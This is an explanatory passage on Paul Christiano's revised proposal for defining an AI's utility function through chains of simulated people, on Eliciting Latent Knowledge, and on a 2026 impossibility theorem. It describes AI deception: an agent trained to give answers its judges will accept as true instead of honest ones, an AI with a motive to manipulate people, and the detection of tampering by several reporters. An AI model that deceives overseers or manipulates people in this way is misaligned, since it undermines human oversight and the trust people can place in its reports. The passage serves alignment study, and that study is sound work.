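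Christiano told Dai he made the change because the people in his 2012 definition were very unlike real ones and might reach bad conclusions. Ideally, nobody in the new chain could tell that they were helping to define a utility function, because their world would look exactly like one the AI might really bring about. This challenges the premise that inner agents work out where they are. The AI also reasons about these people very abstractly, without predicting their words in detail, so they have few ways to affect its estimate through what they say.

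The simulated agents say what they want for their own future, without having to compare their world with any other. If the AI couldn't provide what they want, it considers a different course. Ideally, the agents don't know that this is about to happen.

In exchange, Christiano gives up a complete definition of U. The 2012 proposal described a program that would produce U if anyone could run it, whereas the new one depends on the quality of the AI's answers. *Eliciting latent knowledge* is pessimistic about getting honest answers from large models that have learned to do their own optimising. Its practical advice includes training several different reporters and treating an action as suspect if any of them reports tampering.

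Friedl and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, proved that no training method based only on feedback about an agent's behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent, even if the feedback is perfect. An agent might instead learn to give the answers that people would judge to be true. As long as the judges make no mistakes, it behaves just like an honest agent, so feedback can't distinguish the two. The theorem doesn't rule out methods that look inside the AI. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* describes one such method as its most exciting approach, which is to trace why an AI's answers are consistent with each other.

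People in the chain may also pretend to be happy so that the AI doesn't choose a different future. Christiano argued that if people always prefer the future they find themselves in, the AI loses nothing by failing to gather the resources they will need later. He thought designers couldn't give it a reason to gather them without also giving it a motive to manipulate people.

The chain may not entirely exclude hypothetical deliberators. Christiano lets people in the chain delegate to a digital process that makes predictions about hypothetical humans. They might be tempted to do this because ten thousand years of thinking would otherwise take them ten thousand years. If they did, the AI would again have to estimate the conclusions of people who knew that it was trying to predict them.
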